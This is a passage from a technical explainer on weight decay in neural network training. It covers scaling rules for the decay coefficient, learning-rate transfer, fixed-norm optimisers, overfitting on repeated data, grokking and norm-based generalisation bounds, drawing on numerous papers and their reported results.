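This description is only approximate, because each update depends on the current weights, so changing λ also changes the updates. For scale-invariant networks, however, Wang and Aitchison proved that two AdamW runs compute exactly the same function at every step if they have the same ηλ throughout and the same ratio of the initial learning rate to the size of the initial weights (with ε rescaled to match). For a given ηλ, the learning rate therefore matters mainly near the start of training.

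### How the best timescale changes with the amount of data

Wang and Aitchison measured the timescale in epochs and expected its best value to stay the same as the dataset grew. They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer for 100 epochs on subsets of 80,000 to 1.28 million small ImageNet images. The best λ fell steeply as the subsets grew, but the best timescale in epochs was fairly stable. They saw the same pattern with a 124-million-parameter language model trained for about four epochs on a quarter, a half and all of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

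The number of epochs was the same for every subset, so the best timescale was also a stable fraction of the run. Under this rule, λ should be a tenth as large when there is ten times as much data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for the original AdamW convention, making λ inversely proportional to the number of steps.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found a different pattern when models see each token only once. Write B for the number of tokens in a batch and D for the total number of training tokens, so that the run has D/B steps. As a fraction of the run, the timescale is

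τ = B/(ηλD)

They trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers often go far beyond that, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The best τ fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tokens per parameter:

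τ = 1.084 × (tokens per parameter)^(−0.527)

The fit has an R² of 0.975. It also predicted the best τ well for larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues had left out, including one that used 1,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

Rearranging the definition of τ gives the weight decay to use:

λ = B/(ηDτ)

For a model with one billion parameters, batches of 0.5 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 0.001, this gives:

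| Tokens per parameter | Steps | τ | Timescale in steps | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 0.224 | 8,900 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 400,000 | 0.066 | 27,000 | 0.038 |
| 1,280 | 2,560,000 | 0.025 | 64,000 | 0.016 |

The default of 0.1 is close to the best value in the first row but more than six times the best value in the last. With ten times as much data, the best λ falls by a factor of three, whereas it would fall by a factor of ten if τ were constant.

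The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Aitchison's language-model experiment covered only a fourfold range of data and tried values of λ spaced by factors of two. Over that range, the *Power Lines* formula predicts that τ halves, which is one step on their grid. The formula is the better guide for one-pass training because it comes from one-pass runs over a much wider range.

The formula assumes that longer runs use the same learning rate as shorter ones, but many developers lower it for longer runs. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combines the formula with another group's finding that the best learning rate for a given model is proportional to D^(−0.32). The weight decay then needs to fall only as D^(−0.16), so ten times as much data divides η by 2.1 and λ by 1.4. The paper applies this to Muon, but notes that it has not shown the combined rule to be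 the best.

### Batch size, and whether to tune λ or η

Bergsma and colleagues found that, for a fixed model and data set, the best τ hardly changes with the batch size B, so the best λ is proportional to B. Doubling the batch in the example above to one million tokens raises the best λ from 0.11 to 0.22.

This holds only up to the critical batch size, at which reaching a given loss takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Beyond that size, the examples in a batch become more redundant, and the best λ levels off or falls. Under the fitted law, the critical size is about 5.5 million tokens for the example at 20 tokens per parameter, so a batch of 0.5 million tokens is well below it.

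Changing η would also change τ, so Bergsma and colleagues compared adjusting η with adjusting λ on a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the loss on held-out text. Each sequence has 2,048 tokens, and the default λ is 0.1.

| Sequences per batch | Both at default | η tuned | λ tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2.595 | 2.583 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 2.570 | 2.570 | 2.565 |
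| 252 | 2.563 | 2.563 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 2.573 | 2.571 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.599 | 2.597 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.649 | 2.625 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.755 | 2.754 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.923 | 2.923 | 2.891 |

Tuning λ gave the lower loss at six of the eight batch sizes, but most of the differences are small. Across runs of a smaller model with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the loss was just under 0.003. The clear gains from tuning λ are at the two largest batches, both above the critical size of about 2,100 sequences, where λ is no longer proportional to B.

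A better reason to adjust λ is that its best value is easier to predict than that of the learning rate η. The best η did not vary with batch size in the same way, and above a certain η the loss spiked and training never recovered.

Bergsma and colleagues used one data set, one context length, one optimiser and one learning-rate schedule, in which the rate rose for the first tenth of the run and then fell linearly to zero. They calculated τ from the peak learning rate, so their constants are a starting point for schedules with a different shape. They also did not search all combinations of η and λ at large scale, so a better pair may exist.

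### Reusing a learning rate in a wider model

Tuning the learning rate directly on the largest models takes too much compute, so developers tune it on a narrow model and transfer it to a wide one. The usual method is the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which divides Adam's learning rate by m when the network becomes m times as wide.

The reasoning behind μP concerns the start of training, when the weights are random. Each unit in a layer adds up C products of weights and inputs. Because the weights are random, these products partly cancel, and their sum grows only like √C. An update is built from the inputs, so its products with them tend to have the same sign, and their sum grows like C. The same relative change in the weights therefore changes the output of a wider layer more. μP compensates by reducing the relative size of the updates by a factor of √m, which for Adam means dividing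 η by m.

Weight decay complicates μP's learning-rate scaling later in training. At the equilibrium norm, each step changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), so dividing η by m with λ fixed preserves μP's smaller relative updates throughout the run. Multiplying λ by m at the same time keeps ηλ fixed and eventually cancels the reduction. This contradicts μP, but several groups had found that it made learning rates transfer better. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this in 2025 with Llama-style models of up to one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well across widths when ηλ was fixed, but changed with width when only λ was fixed.

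To find out why, they measured how much a relative change in a layer's weights changes its output. At the start, this sensitivity was greater in the wider model, as μP assumes. It soon fell to about one at both widths, so equal relative changes in the weights then produced equal relative changes in the output. They show that μP's assumption can fail when the batch is large compared with the width, as it often is in practice, because an update that averages over many examples can't line up closely with each one.

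On this account, μP mainly helps by keeping the early updates of wide models small. It works like a longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak. Kosson and colleagues found that a stronger warm-up could largely replace μP's scaling.

Suppose η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1 work well at a width of 256. For a width of 2,048, μP reduces η to 0.000125, and λ should rise to 0.8. If λ stays at 0.1, the averaging timescale grows from 10,000 to 80,000 steps, and the relative change per step at equilibrium falls from 1.4% to 0.5%. In a library that follows the original AdamW convention, λ can stay the same because the decay step doesn't contain η. The *Power Lines* formula already gives the higher λ if its η is the learning rate after μP's division.

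### Reducing the decay as the learning rate falls

In PyTorch, the fraction of the weights that decay removes at each step, ηλ, falls in proportion to the learning rate. Apte proposes that it should fall faster, by multiplying λ by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak:

w ← (1 − λη²/η_max)w − ηu

If the weight decay coefficient falls in proportion to the learning rate, the decay step is a hundredth of its largest value when the learning rate is a tenth of its peak. With a constant coefficient, it would be a tenth. Aaron Defazio proposed this scaling in 2025 to stop gradients from growing near the end of training.

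Apte's argument for the rule starts from a loss with one weight, (a/2)(w − c)², whose minimum is at c. Gradient descent with constant λ gives

w ← w − ηa(w − c) − ηλw = (1 − η(a + λ))w + ηac

Setting the new w equal to the old one shows that the steps stop at

w* = ac/(a + λ)

Subtracting w* from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance to w* by 1 − η(a + λ). If η never exceeds 1/(a + λ) and its values over all steps add up to infinity, training converges to w* from any starting point and misses the minimum, even if η approaches zero. With a = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, it settles at 0.909.

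Apte's rule replaces λ with λη/η_max, so the balance point moves towards c as η falls. At a tenth of the peak learning rate, it is 0.990. Constant weight decay multiplies c by a/(a + λ), which is the ridge shrinkage factor with a in place of d², but in one-pass training this shrinkage does little to reduce variance and so offset the bias.

Apte tested the rule with Muon on mixture-of-experts language models trained on 600 to 650 tokens per active parameter. The last column gives the reduction in steps needed to match the best loss with constant λ.

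| Total parameters | Loss, constant λ | Loss, scaled λ | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 million | 3.350 | 3.297 | 21.7% |
| 265 million | 2.971 | 2.915 | 27.5% |
| 520 million | 2.799 | 2.754 | 26.5% |
| 932 million | 2.675 | 2.630 | 29.4% |

Using λ = 0.1 in every run favours the new rule. For the largest model, the *Power Lines* formula gives about 0.06 or less, although Bergsma and colleagues fitted it to AdamW and to models without experts. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting a λ that was too large for such a long run.

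The one-weight proof doesn't fully explain the gain either, because the size of a scale-invariant weight matrix has no effect on the loss. The rule does change how fast such weights change direction. AdamW's equilibrium formula gives a norm proportional to √(η/λ), which falls with the learning rate if λ is constant but stays the same under Apte's rule. Similarly, with Muon in the largest model, the norm fell by about 60% from its peak with constant λ but stayed almost flat with scaled λ. By the end, the weights were about 5.4 times as large under the scaled rule, so the same η changed their direction much more slowly. A baseline with a steeper learning-rate schedule might have closed part of the gap.

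At least two 2026 models use a similar relation between decay and learning rate. Apte reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, a frontier-scale model, using Muon with a decay step proportional to λη², and that this kept the size of the weights stable across runs of different lengths. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses λ ∝ η² to choose the peak values for each run. Its λ is proportional to the batch size and to D^(−0.64), so ten times as much data divides λ by 4.4. These exponents carry over unchanged only to a library that uses the same convention for λ. Setting λ ∝ η² keeps the equilibrium norm the same from run to run if λ alone is the fraction removed per step, but not if the library also multiplies λ by η.

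### Fixing the norm instead of decaying the weights

Hyperball fixes the norm of each weight matrix, so those matrices need no λ. Wen and colleagues found that this also helps the learning rate transfer across model sizes. Across models with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. Hyperball's best learning rate also varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048.

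They also trained a 130-million-parameter model on between 1 billion and 128 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate each time. Muon with Hyperball reached a lower loss than Muon with weight decay at every training length. Within a run, Hyperball's loss is typically slightly higher at first, then drops below that of weight decay as the learning rate falls.

Later experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the effective learning rate, η/‖W‖. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained pairs of models with different learning rates and weight norms but the same η/‖W‖ at every step. In 26 comparisons, on models with up to one billion parameters, the median difference in loss over the course of training was 0.0025, smaller than the difference of 0.011 to 0.016 from changing only the random seed.

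They then applied the same test to weight decay. A run with λ = 0 normally differed greatly from a run with λ = 0.1, but when they adjusted the λ = 0 run's learning rate to match the other run's η/‖W‖, their losses differed by only 0.0048 on average. Adjusting the learning rate of Muon with weight decay likewise reproduced a Hyperball run to within 0.0012. This extends the experiment in which D'Angelo and colleagues replaced weight decay in a small GPT-2 with an adjusted learning rate.

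Exact scale invariance can't fully explain the match. Liu and colleagues made a network more scale-invariant by fixing its normalisation gains, but the difference between matched runs grew from 0.005 to 0.018. They can't yet explain this. The match was also less precise when the learning rate and the norm oscillated quickly.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues proved in *HyperTransfer* (2026) that for scale-invariant networks, an ordinary optimiser and its Hyperball version can follow the same path if their effective learning rates and internal averages match. In experiments, they made each method reproduce the other's loss curve. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) also reproduced the behaviour of a Hyperball-style optimiser by changing only Muon's learning-rate schedule.

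This makes optimisers hard to compare fairly. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, a schedule that ended at 10% of the peak learning rate lowered the effective rate to 10% of its peak with Hyperball, but to 4.7% with weight decay. Muon with Hyperball still did better after they matched these ratios, so the mismatch did not fully explain its advantage. But ordinary Muon gained the same advantage when they gave it the learning-rate schedule implied by the Hyperball run. Fixing the norm is therefore mainly a convenient way to get a good effective schedule. It removes the need to tune λ and makes the learning rate easier to transfer, but a team with a well-tuned schedule may gain little by switching.

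### Choosing λ for a model that will be fine-tuned

These rules are all meant to minimise pretraining loss. But most developers train the base model further, for example on worked solutions to problems, and a model with a slightly higher loss may learn more from this fine-tuning. Researchers call a model's ability to learn from further training its plasticity.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values of λ and fine-tuned each one. The last column gives the λ with the best average performance across six reasoning tasks.

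| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ by pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best λ after fine-tuning was higher than the one that minimised the pretraining loss, and in the fifth the two were equal. The last row is the most striking case, with pretraining losses of 2.6088 for λ = 0.1, 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0. The difference in loss between 0.1 and 1.0 is about twice the improvement that Apte's rule gave the largest model, yet both models with a larger λ did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with 0.1.

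Models trained with a larger λ also did better on five language-understanding tasks and a safety task. The pattern held when Han and colleagues varied the pretraining learning rate and the fine-tuning learning rate, batch size and weight decay.

The reason is less clear. With larger λ, a linear classifier predicted a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from the model's activations, so the model may have had less to learn during fine-tuning. The generalisation gap also shrank.

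A third effect was on attention, where the product of two weight matrices determines how strongly each token attends to the others. An L2 penalty on the two factors acts like an L1 penalty on the singular values of their product, as in the earlier β = uv example, so it favours a low-rank product. The effective rank of this product was nearly full at λ = 0.1 and about half as large at λ = 1.0. These effects accompany the improvement, but the experiments don't show that any of them causes it.

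Han and colleagues tested models with at most four billion parameters, and tried only a few values of λ for some of them. They warn that for very large or heavily overtrained models, the increase in pretraining loss may outweigh the gain in plasticity. The best values in their table also depend on their learning rates and batch sizes, so copying λ = 1.0 into another recipe would be a mistake. It is safer to pretrain small models with the λ from the *Power Lines* formula and with two or three times that value, fine-tune them all on the intended tasks, and choose λ from the results.

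## When weight decay prevents overfitting: repeated data and delayed generalisation

Networks overfit little in one-pass pretraining. Preventing overfitting, the original purpose of weight decay, matters more when a network sees the same examples many times and has enough parameters to memorise them.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much image networks can memorise. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A convolutional network with 1.6 million parameters still reproduced the labels of all 50,000 training images, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

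Most of these runs used no weight decay. With weight decay, the same network and simpler fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, but a small version of AlexNet, an older convolutional design, failed to converge.

This is a problem for the theory that explains generalisation by limited complexity. For networks that can reproduce any labelling, the Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of one, so the bound on the generalisation gap is useless. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that if the networks could effectively represent only simple functions, their generalisation gap would be small, so the unavoidable errors on new data would have appeared as training errors too.

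Zhang and colleagues also removed weight decay from networks trained on the real labels. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. Random cropping means training on slightly shifted versions of each image.

| Network | Random cropping | With decay | Without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Yes | 89.05 | 89.31 |
| Inception | No | 86.03 | 85.75 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | No | 83.00 | 82.00 |
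| AlexNet | Yes | 81.22 | 79.66 |
| AlexNet | No | 77.36 | 76.07 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | No | 53.35 | 52.39 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | No | 50.39 | 50.51 |

Removing weight decay lowered test accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points and sometimes raised it slightly, while removing random cropping lowered it by 3 to 4 points. An earlier experiment in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) found that test performance kept improving as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data, even when 5% of the labels were random. Tuned weight decay again added only a slight improvement.

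Decay mattered much more on ImageNet. With weight decay as the only regulariser, a larger Inception network reached 90.6% training accuracy and 67.2% test accuracy. Without it, training accuracy rose to 99.5% and test accuracy fell to 59.8%, widening the gap from 23 to 40 points. Early stopping would not have replaced decay, because the best test accuracy at any point in training was 72.6% with decay and 63.2% without. D'Angelo and colleagues cite this study for a gain of about 1–2% on ImageNet, but that figure fits its CIFAR-10 results.

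Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation. Their results support this, since networks generalised well without it and memorised noise even when it was used. Regularisation still reduced overfitting on ImageNet, however. Weight decay also made random ImageNet labels harder to memorise, lowering training accuracy from 95.2% to 87.8%.

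### Language models trained on repeated text

Developers of language models have long avoided this kind of overfitting by adding fresh text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. They asked how best to train on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited compute.

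They began with the usual λ of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. With too many passes, the loss on held-out text rose while the training loss kept falling, which is overfitting. Increasing the model size also eventually raised the held-out loss, which was higher for the model with 1.4 billion parameters than for the one with 600 million.

They then tuned λ together with the other two settings. The last column of the table is the value the *Power Lines* formula would give for the same run if every repeated token counted as new.

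| Parameters | η | Passes | Best λ | λ from the one-pass formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.16 |

The best values are 6 to 20 times what the formula gives. Only the first row is within the range of tokens per parameter used to fit the formula, but even there the difference is far too large to be explained by the spacing of the search, which tried values of λ a factor of two apart.

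With the tuned settings, the loss fell steadily with model size. The best loss with λ = 0.1 was 3.75. Extrapolating from four models, Kim and colleagues estimate that the tuned recipe's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew without limit. Even at 1.4 billion parameters, the tuned model did as well as the old recipe would have done with about twice as much text.

Since the learning rate and the number of passes changed as well, these results alone don't isolate the effect of weight decay. But Kim and colleagues also varied λ by itself for two of the models, and the best values were again 1.6 for 300 million parameters and 3.2 for 1.4 billion. When they used the smallest model's best value, 0.8, for every model, the loss no longer fell steadily with model size, even though they retuned everything else.

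The best λ also fell as the amount of text grew. When text and parameters grew together, at a little over one unique token per parameter, the best λ stayed near 0.8, with about 16 passes over the text. That is a reasonable starting point for a search, with higher values of λ worth trying for a larger model or less text.

Strong decay is less useful when something else reduces overfitting. Kim and colleagues also trained ensembles, which average the outputs of several independently trained models. The best ensembles usually used half the λ and twice as many passes over the data for each member as worked best for a single model. Each member then overfits more, but averaging cancels some of their individual errors. Decay also did not help when they continued training an existing model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, so a high λ does not always help with repeated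 data.

### Overfitting as a term in the loss

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, changed λ while holding the learning rate, its schedule and the batch size constant. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, although the runs with repeated text covered only models with 25 to 500 million. They described the final loss by the formula

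E + A/Nᵃ + B/(U(1 + R))ᵇ + P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. The first three terms are a standard formula for one-pass training. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the data are, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too few tokens. The third term treats repeated tokens as if they were new.

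The last term is a penalty for repeating data. It is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. The coefficient P sets its size. For each λ, Lovelace and colleagues first fitted the other terms to one-pass runs, then kept them fixed while fitting P to runs with up to 16 passes.

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by 69%. The table applies the fitted values to a 250-million-parameter model trained for 16 passes over 100 million tokens.

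| λ | P | First three terms | Overfitting term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 3.072 | 0.864 | 3.936 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 3.080 | 0.482 | 3.562 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 3.160 | 0.265 | 3.425 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 3.633 | 0.030 | 3.663 |

The best of these values would be 0.1 if all 1.6 billion tokens were new, but it is 1.0 with 16 passes. At 3.0, almost no overfitting remains, but the model learns so much less well from any text that the total loss is higher. This trade-off resembles the one between bias and variance in ridge regression.

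The formula fit the repeated runs fairly well, explaining 95% of the variation in loss at λ = 0.1 and 99% at λ = 1.0. On a more heavily filtered set of educational web pages, P at λ = 0.1 changed by only 5%. A version with more parameters fits better and implies that each extra pass does more damage than the one before.

Lovelace and colleagues used that version to choose the best model size and number of passes for each λ, then trained the recommended models. With 250 million unique tokens and a fairly large compute budget, λ = 1.0 gave a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for λ = 0.1. With twice as much text and the same compute, λ = 0.1 was slightly better (18.5 versus 18.8). Whether strong decay helps therefore depends on how scarce the text is relative to the compute.

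The values of λ in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Lovelace and colleagues used a much lower learning rate, 0.0002. At λ = 1.0, their averaging timescale was 5,000 steps, or about 330 million tokens. Kim and colleagues' best settings had timescales of 55 to 110 million tokens, so their decay was three to six times as strong by this measure. Someone who borrows a setting from either study should match the timescale in tokens rather than λ.

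### Does the smaller norm prevent the overfitting?

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters, with and without weight decay, for either one pass over 96 billion tokens or 96 passes over one billion tokens. Half of the models were autoregressive, the usual kind, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The others were diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens anywhere in a text.

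With one pass over the data, weight decay helped neither the autoregressive nor the diffusion model, and training converged faster without it. D'Angelo and colleagues, however, found a small gain from decay in their one-pass GPT-2 runs. With 96 passes, removing decay made the autoregressive model much worse on both held-out text and benchmarks. The diffusion model hardly overfitted even without decay, although decay still slightly improved its final results. One likely reason it overfitted so little is that it has different tokens to fill in on each pass, so the prediction task changes even when the text repeats.

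Removing weight decay increased the weight norm in all four comparisons but caused severe overfitting in only one. A larger norm therefore produces overfitting only when the data is also repeated and the training task makes memorisation easy.

D'Angelo and colleagues claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser. If this means that weight decay never reduces overfitting, these results contradict it. But the claim can also mean that weight decay does not work by ruling out functions that need large weights. The experiments on repeated text leave that possibility open, because raising λ at a fixed learning rate shrinks the weights but also raises the effective learning rate and shortens the averaging timescale.

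The shorter timescale could matter by itself. In Kim and colleagues' runs, one pass takes about 800 steps. At the peak learning rate, their best settings leave only 2% to 15% of an update in the weights by the time the same text is repeated. With λ = 0.1, about 80% or more is left, so successive updates from the same passage can accumulate. Decay might therefore work by making the model forget individual passages, which differs from preferring simple functions, but none of these experiments tested this conjecture.

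In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, rescaling a network's layers, which leaves its predictions unchanged, reproduced almost all of the gain from decay. A similar control would help here, by testing whether an adjusted learning rate can reproduce the benefit of λ = 1.6 on repeated text. If it can, the size of the weights matters only through its effect on training. Until someone runs that test, the explanation is less certain than the practical advice, which is to search well above λ = 0.1 when a model will see its data many times.

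### Grokking

Networks sometimes memorise their training data and then, much later, start to generalise. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found this delayed improvement, which they named grokking, in small transformers that learned tables of mathematical operations. In one task, the network saw half the entries in a table of division modulo 97 and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to infer all the structure from the entries it saw.

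The network fitted nearly all the training entries within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the missing entries improved little until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Someone who stopped training when the validation loss started to rise would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

Power and colleagues then compared ways of making networks generalise from fewer examples on the table for combining permutations of five objects. Weight decay had the largest effect. Within 100,000 steps, networks trained with it needed less than half as many examples as with most of the alternatives. The weight decay runs used AdamW with λ = 1 and η = 0.001, which gives an averaging timescale of 1,000 steps.

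They also tried decay that pulled the weights back towards their random initial values instead of towards zero. This helped almost as much. If the benefit came only from keeping weights near zero, this should have helped much less. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit. Adding noise to the gradients or to the weights also improved generalisation.

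### The weight-norm account

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that grokking happens when a network starts with weights that are too large. They trained networks with the weight norm fixed at a series of values. As the norm increased, the training loss fell from a high value to nearly zero and stayed there, while the test loss fell to a minimum near a critical norm and then rose.

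A network that starts well above the critical norm can therefore fit its training data without generalising. The gradient then almost vanishes, and without any regularisation the weights stay where they are. Weight decay slowly shrinks them towards the critical norm. If decay is the only thing moving the weights, and they start at a norm w₀ above the critical norm w_c, this takes about

ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ)

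steps. With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and a starting norm twice the critical one, the wait is about 6,900 steps. With λ = 0.01, it is ten times as long.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on 100 examples to match the outputs of another network of the same design. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, it never generalised without decay, generalised slowly with λ = 0.03, and generalised faster with λ = 1. The number of steps needed to fit the training data did not depend on λ, but the number needed to generalise was inversely proportional to λ. When the initial weights were half the standard size, the network generalised quickly at every λ, including zero.

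Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on ordinary data. A network trained on handwritten digits showed it when they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. Enlarging the initial weights sixfold had a similar but weaker effect on a network trained on film reviews. Holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay on an arithmetic task. These results are better evidence than a norm that merely falls as accuracy rises, because the researchers changed the norm themselves. But fixing the norm also changes how far each step turns the weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights' size.

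Standard initial weights are already small enough to avoid grokking on most image tasks, yet arithmetic tasks show grokking without enlarged weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the network represents the numbers. Memorising a table with poor representations takes large weights. Once the network has found representations that reflect the structure of the operation, much smaller weights are enough, and the weights left over from memorising are too large. In their runs, the weight norm rose well above its initial value as the network memorised and fell below that value when the network generalised.

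### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in their million-step run on division to show how late generalisation can begin. Weight decay can shorten the delay, but grokking doesn't depend on it. Liu and colleagues also found grokking without weight decay (λ = 0). They trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with initial weights three times the standard size, and its test loss dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. They infer that some implicit regularisation in the training process caused the drop. That may be right, but the formula for the delay no longer applies, since it gives an infinite delay when λ is zero.

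Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which predict an outcome from its correlation with outcomes at similar inputs. Explanations that rely on features specific to neural networks therefore can't cover every case. Miller and colleagues also induced grokking on arithmetic tasks by adding inputs with irrelevant information.

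The example of the two thermometers in the vat shows how generalisation can be delayed in a linear model. Suppose the measurements have no errors, so the correct coefficients are 1 and 1, and gradient descent starts at −8 and 10. The starting fit misses the training outcomes by at most 0.09, but for a new reading of x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2.2 it predicts 6.0 instead of 4.2. Each step removes a fraction ηd² of the error along the difference direction, where d² is about 0.0001. With η = 0.03, it takes about 800,000 steps to reduce the error at the new reading from 1.8 to 0.18. Adding a ridge penalty with λ = 0.1 raises the fraction to η(d² + λ) and reduces the number of steps to about 770.

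In this example, the norm falls from 12.8 to 1.4 as the predictions improve, which is consistent with the weight-norm account. Now suppose the correct coefficients are −8 and 10, and gradient descent starts at 1 and 1. The initial training errors are just as small and the delay without a penalty is just as long, because the data still contain very little information about the difference between the thermometers. But the norm now has to rise from 1.4 to 12.8 before the model generalises, and the ridge penalty would prevent it from reaching that value.

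## Bounding generalisation by a norm: what the theorems promise

The vat example shows that a small norm does not always go with accurate predictions. This is consistent with norm-based generalisation bounds, which are theorems that make a weaker claim: they use the size of the weights to calculate a limit that the generalisation gap almost certainly stays below. A model with large weights gets a weaker guarantee, but it may still predict perfectly.

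The bound for linear functions is BR/√n, where B is the limit on the L2 norm of the coefficients, R is the limit on the L2 norm of the inputs, and n is the number of training examples. It doesn't depend on the number of coefficients, so a model with a million coefficients gets the same guarantee as a model with ten if B, R and n are the same. Norms looked promising because a similar bound for neural networks could explain why they generalise even though they often have more weights than training examples.

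### The size of the weights and their number

Early generalisation bounds depended on the number of weights in a network. In the late 1980s, Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived a number of training examples sufficient for a network of threshold units to generalise. This number grows at least as fast as the number of weights, but many networks that worked well in practice were trained on far fewer examples.

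Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. Take a two-layer network of units with an S-shaped response, p inputs and n training examples, and suppose that the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most A. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors,

error on new data ≤ training term + A³√(ln p/n)

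The training term is the share of training examples whose output has the wrong sign or is too close to zero. Training to a low squared error keeps this share small. For example, if the targets are +1 and −1 and the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the outputs can have the wrong sign or an absolute value below 0.5.

The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. With 1,000 inputs and A = 2, the second term falls to 0.1 at about 44,000 examples. Doubling A multiplies the required number of examples by 64. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, since both keep the weights small while reducing the training error.

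The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. An earlier conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, covers networks with k layers. The power of A is then k(k + 1)/2, which is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten.

### Why the margin has to enter

A classifier's error rate depends only on which class gets the highest score. Halving every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases divides all its scores by eight, but every prediction stays the same. Scaling down the weights can therefore make the norm arbitrarily small without changing the error rate.

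Training with the cross-entropy loss causes the opposite problem, since the weights can keep growing after the network fits every training example. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the norm then depends mostly on how long the network was trained, so comparing the raw norms of networks trained with different optimisers is meaningless.

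The remedy is to compare the norm with the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores are 7, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the margin is 3. Halving the weights of the three-layer network divides both the margin and the product of the three layers' norms by eight, so the margin falls to 0.375 but the ratio stays the same.

Margin bounds use a threshold M and have the form

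error on new data ≤ share of training examples with a margin below M + complexity/M

A higher M shrinks the last term but leaves more training examples with margins below M. Neyshabur and colleagues set M so that 5% of the examples had margins below it, because the smallest margin in a training set can depend on a single unusual example.

### The path norm

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proposed a norm that stays the same when a ReLU unit's input weights grow and its output weights shrink by the same factor. For every route from an input to the output, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the results:

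φ = Σ over routes of |w₁ · w₂ ⋯ wₖ|

(More general versions raise each product to a power before adding and take the corresponding root at the end.)

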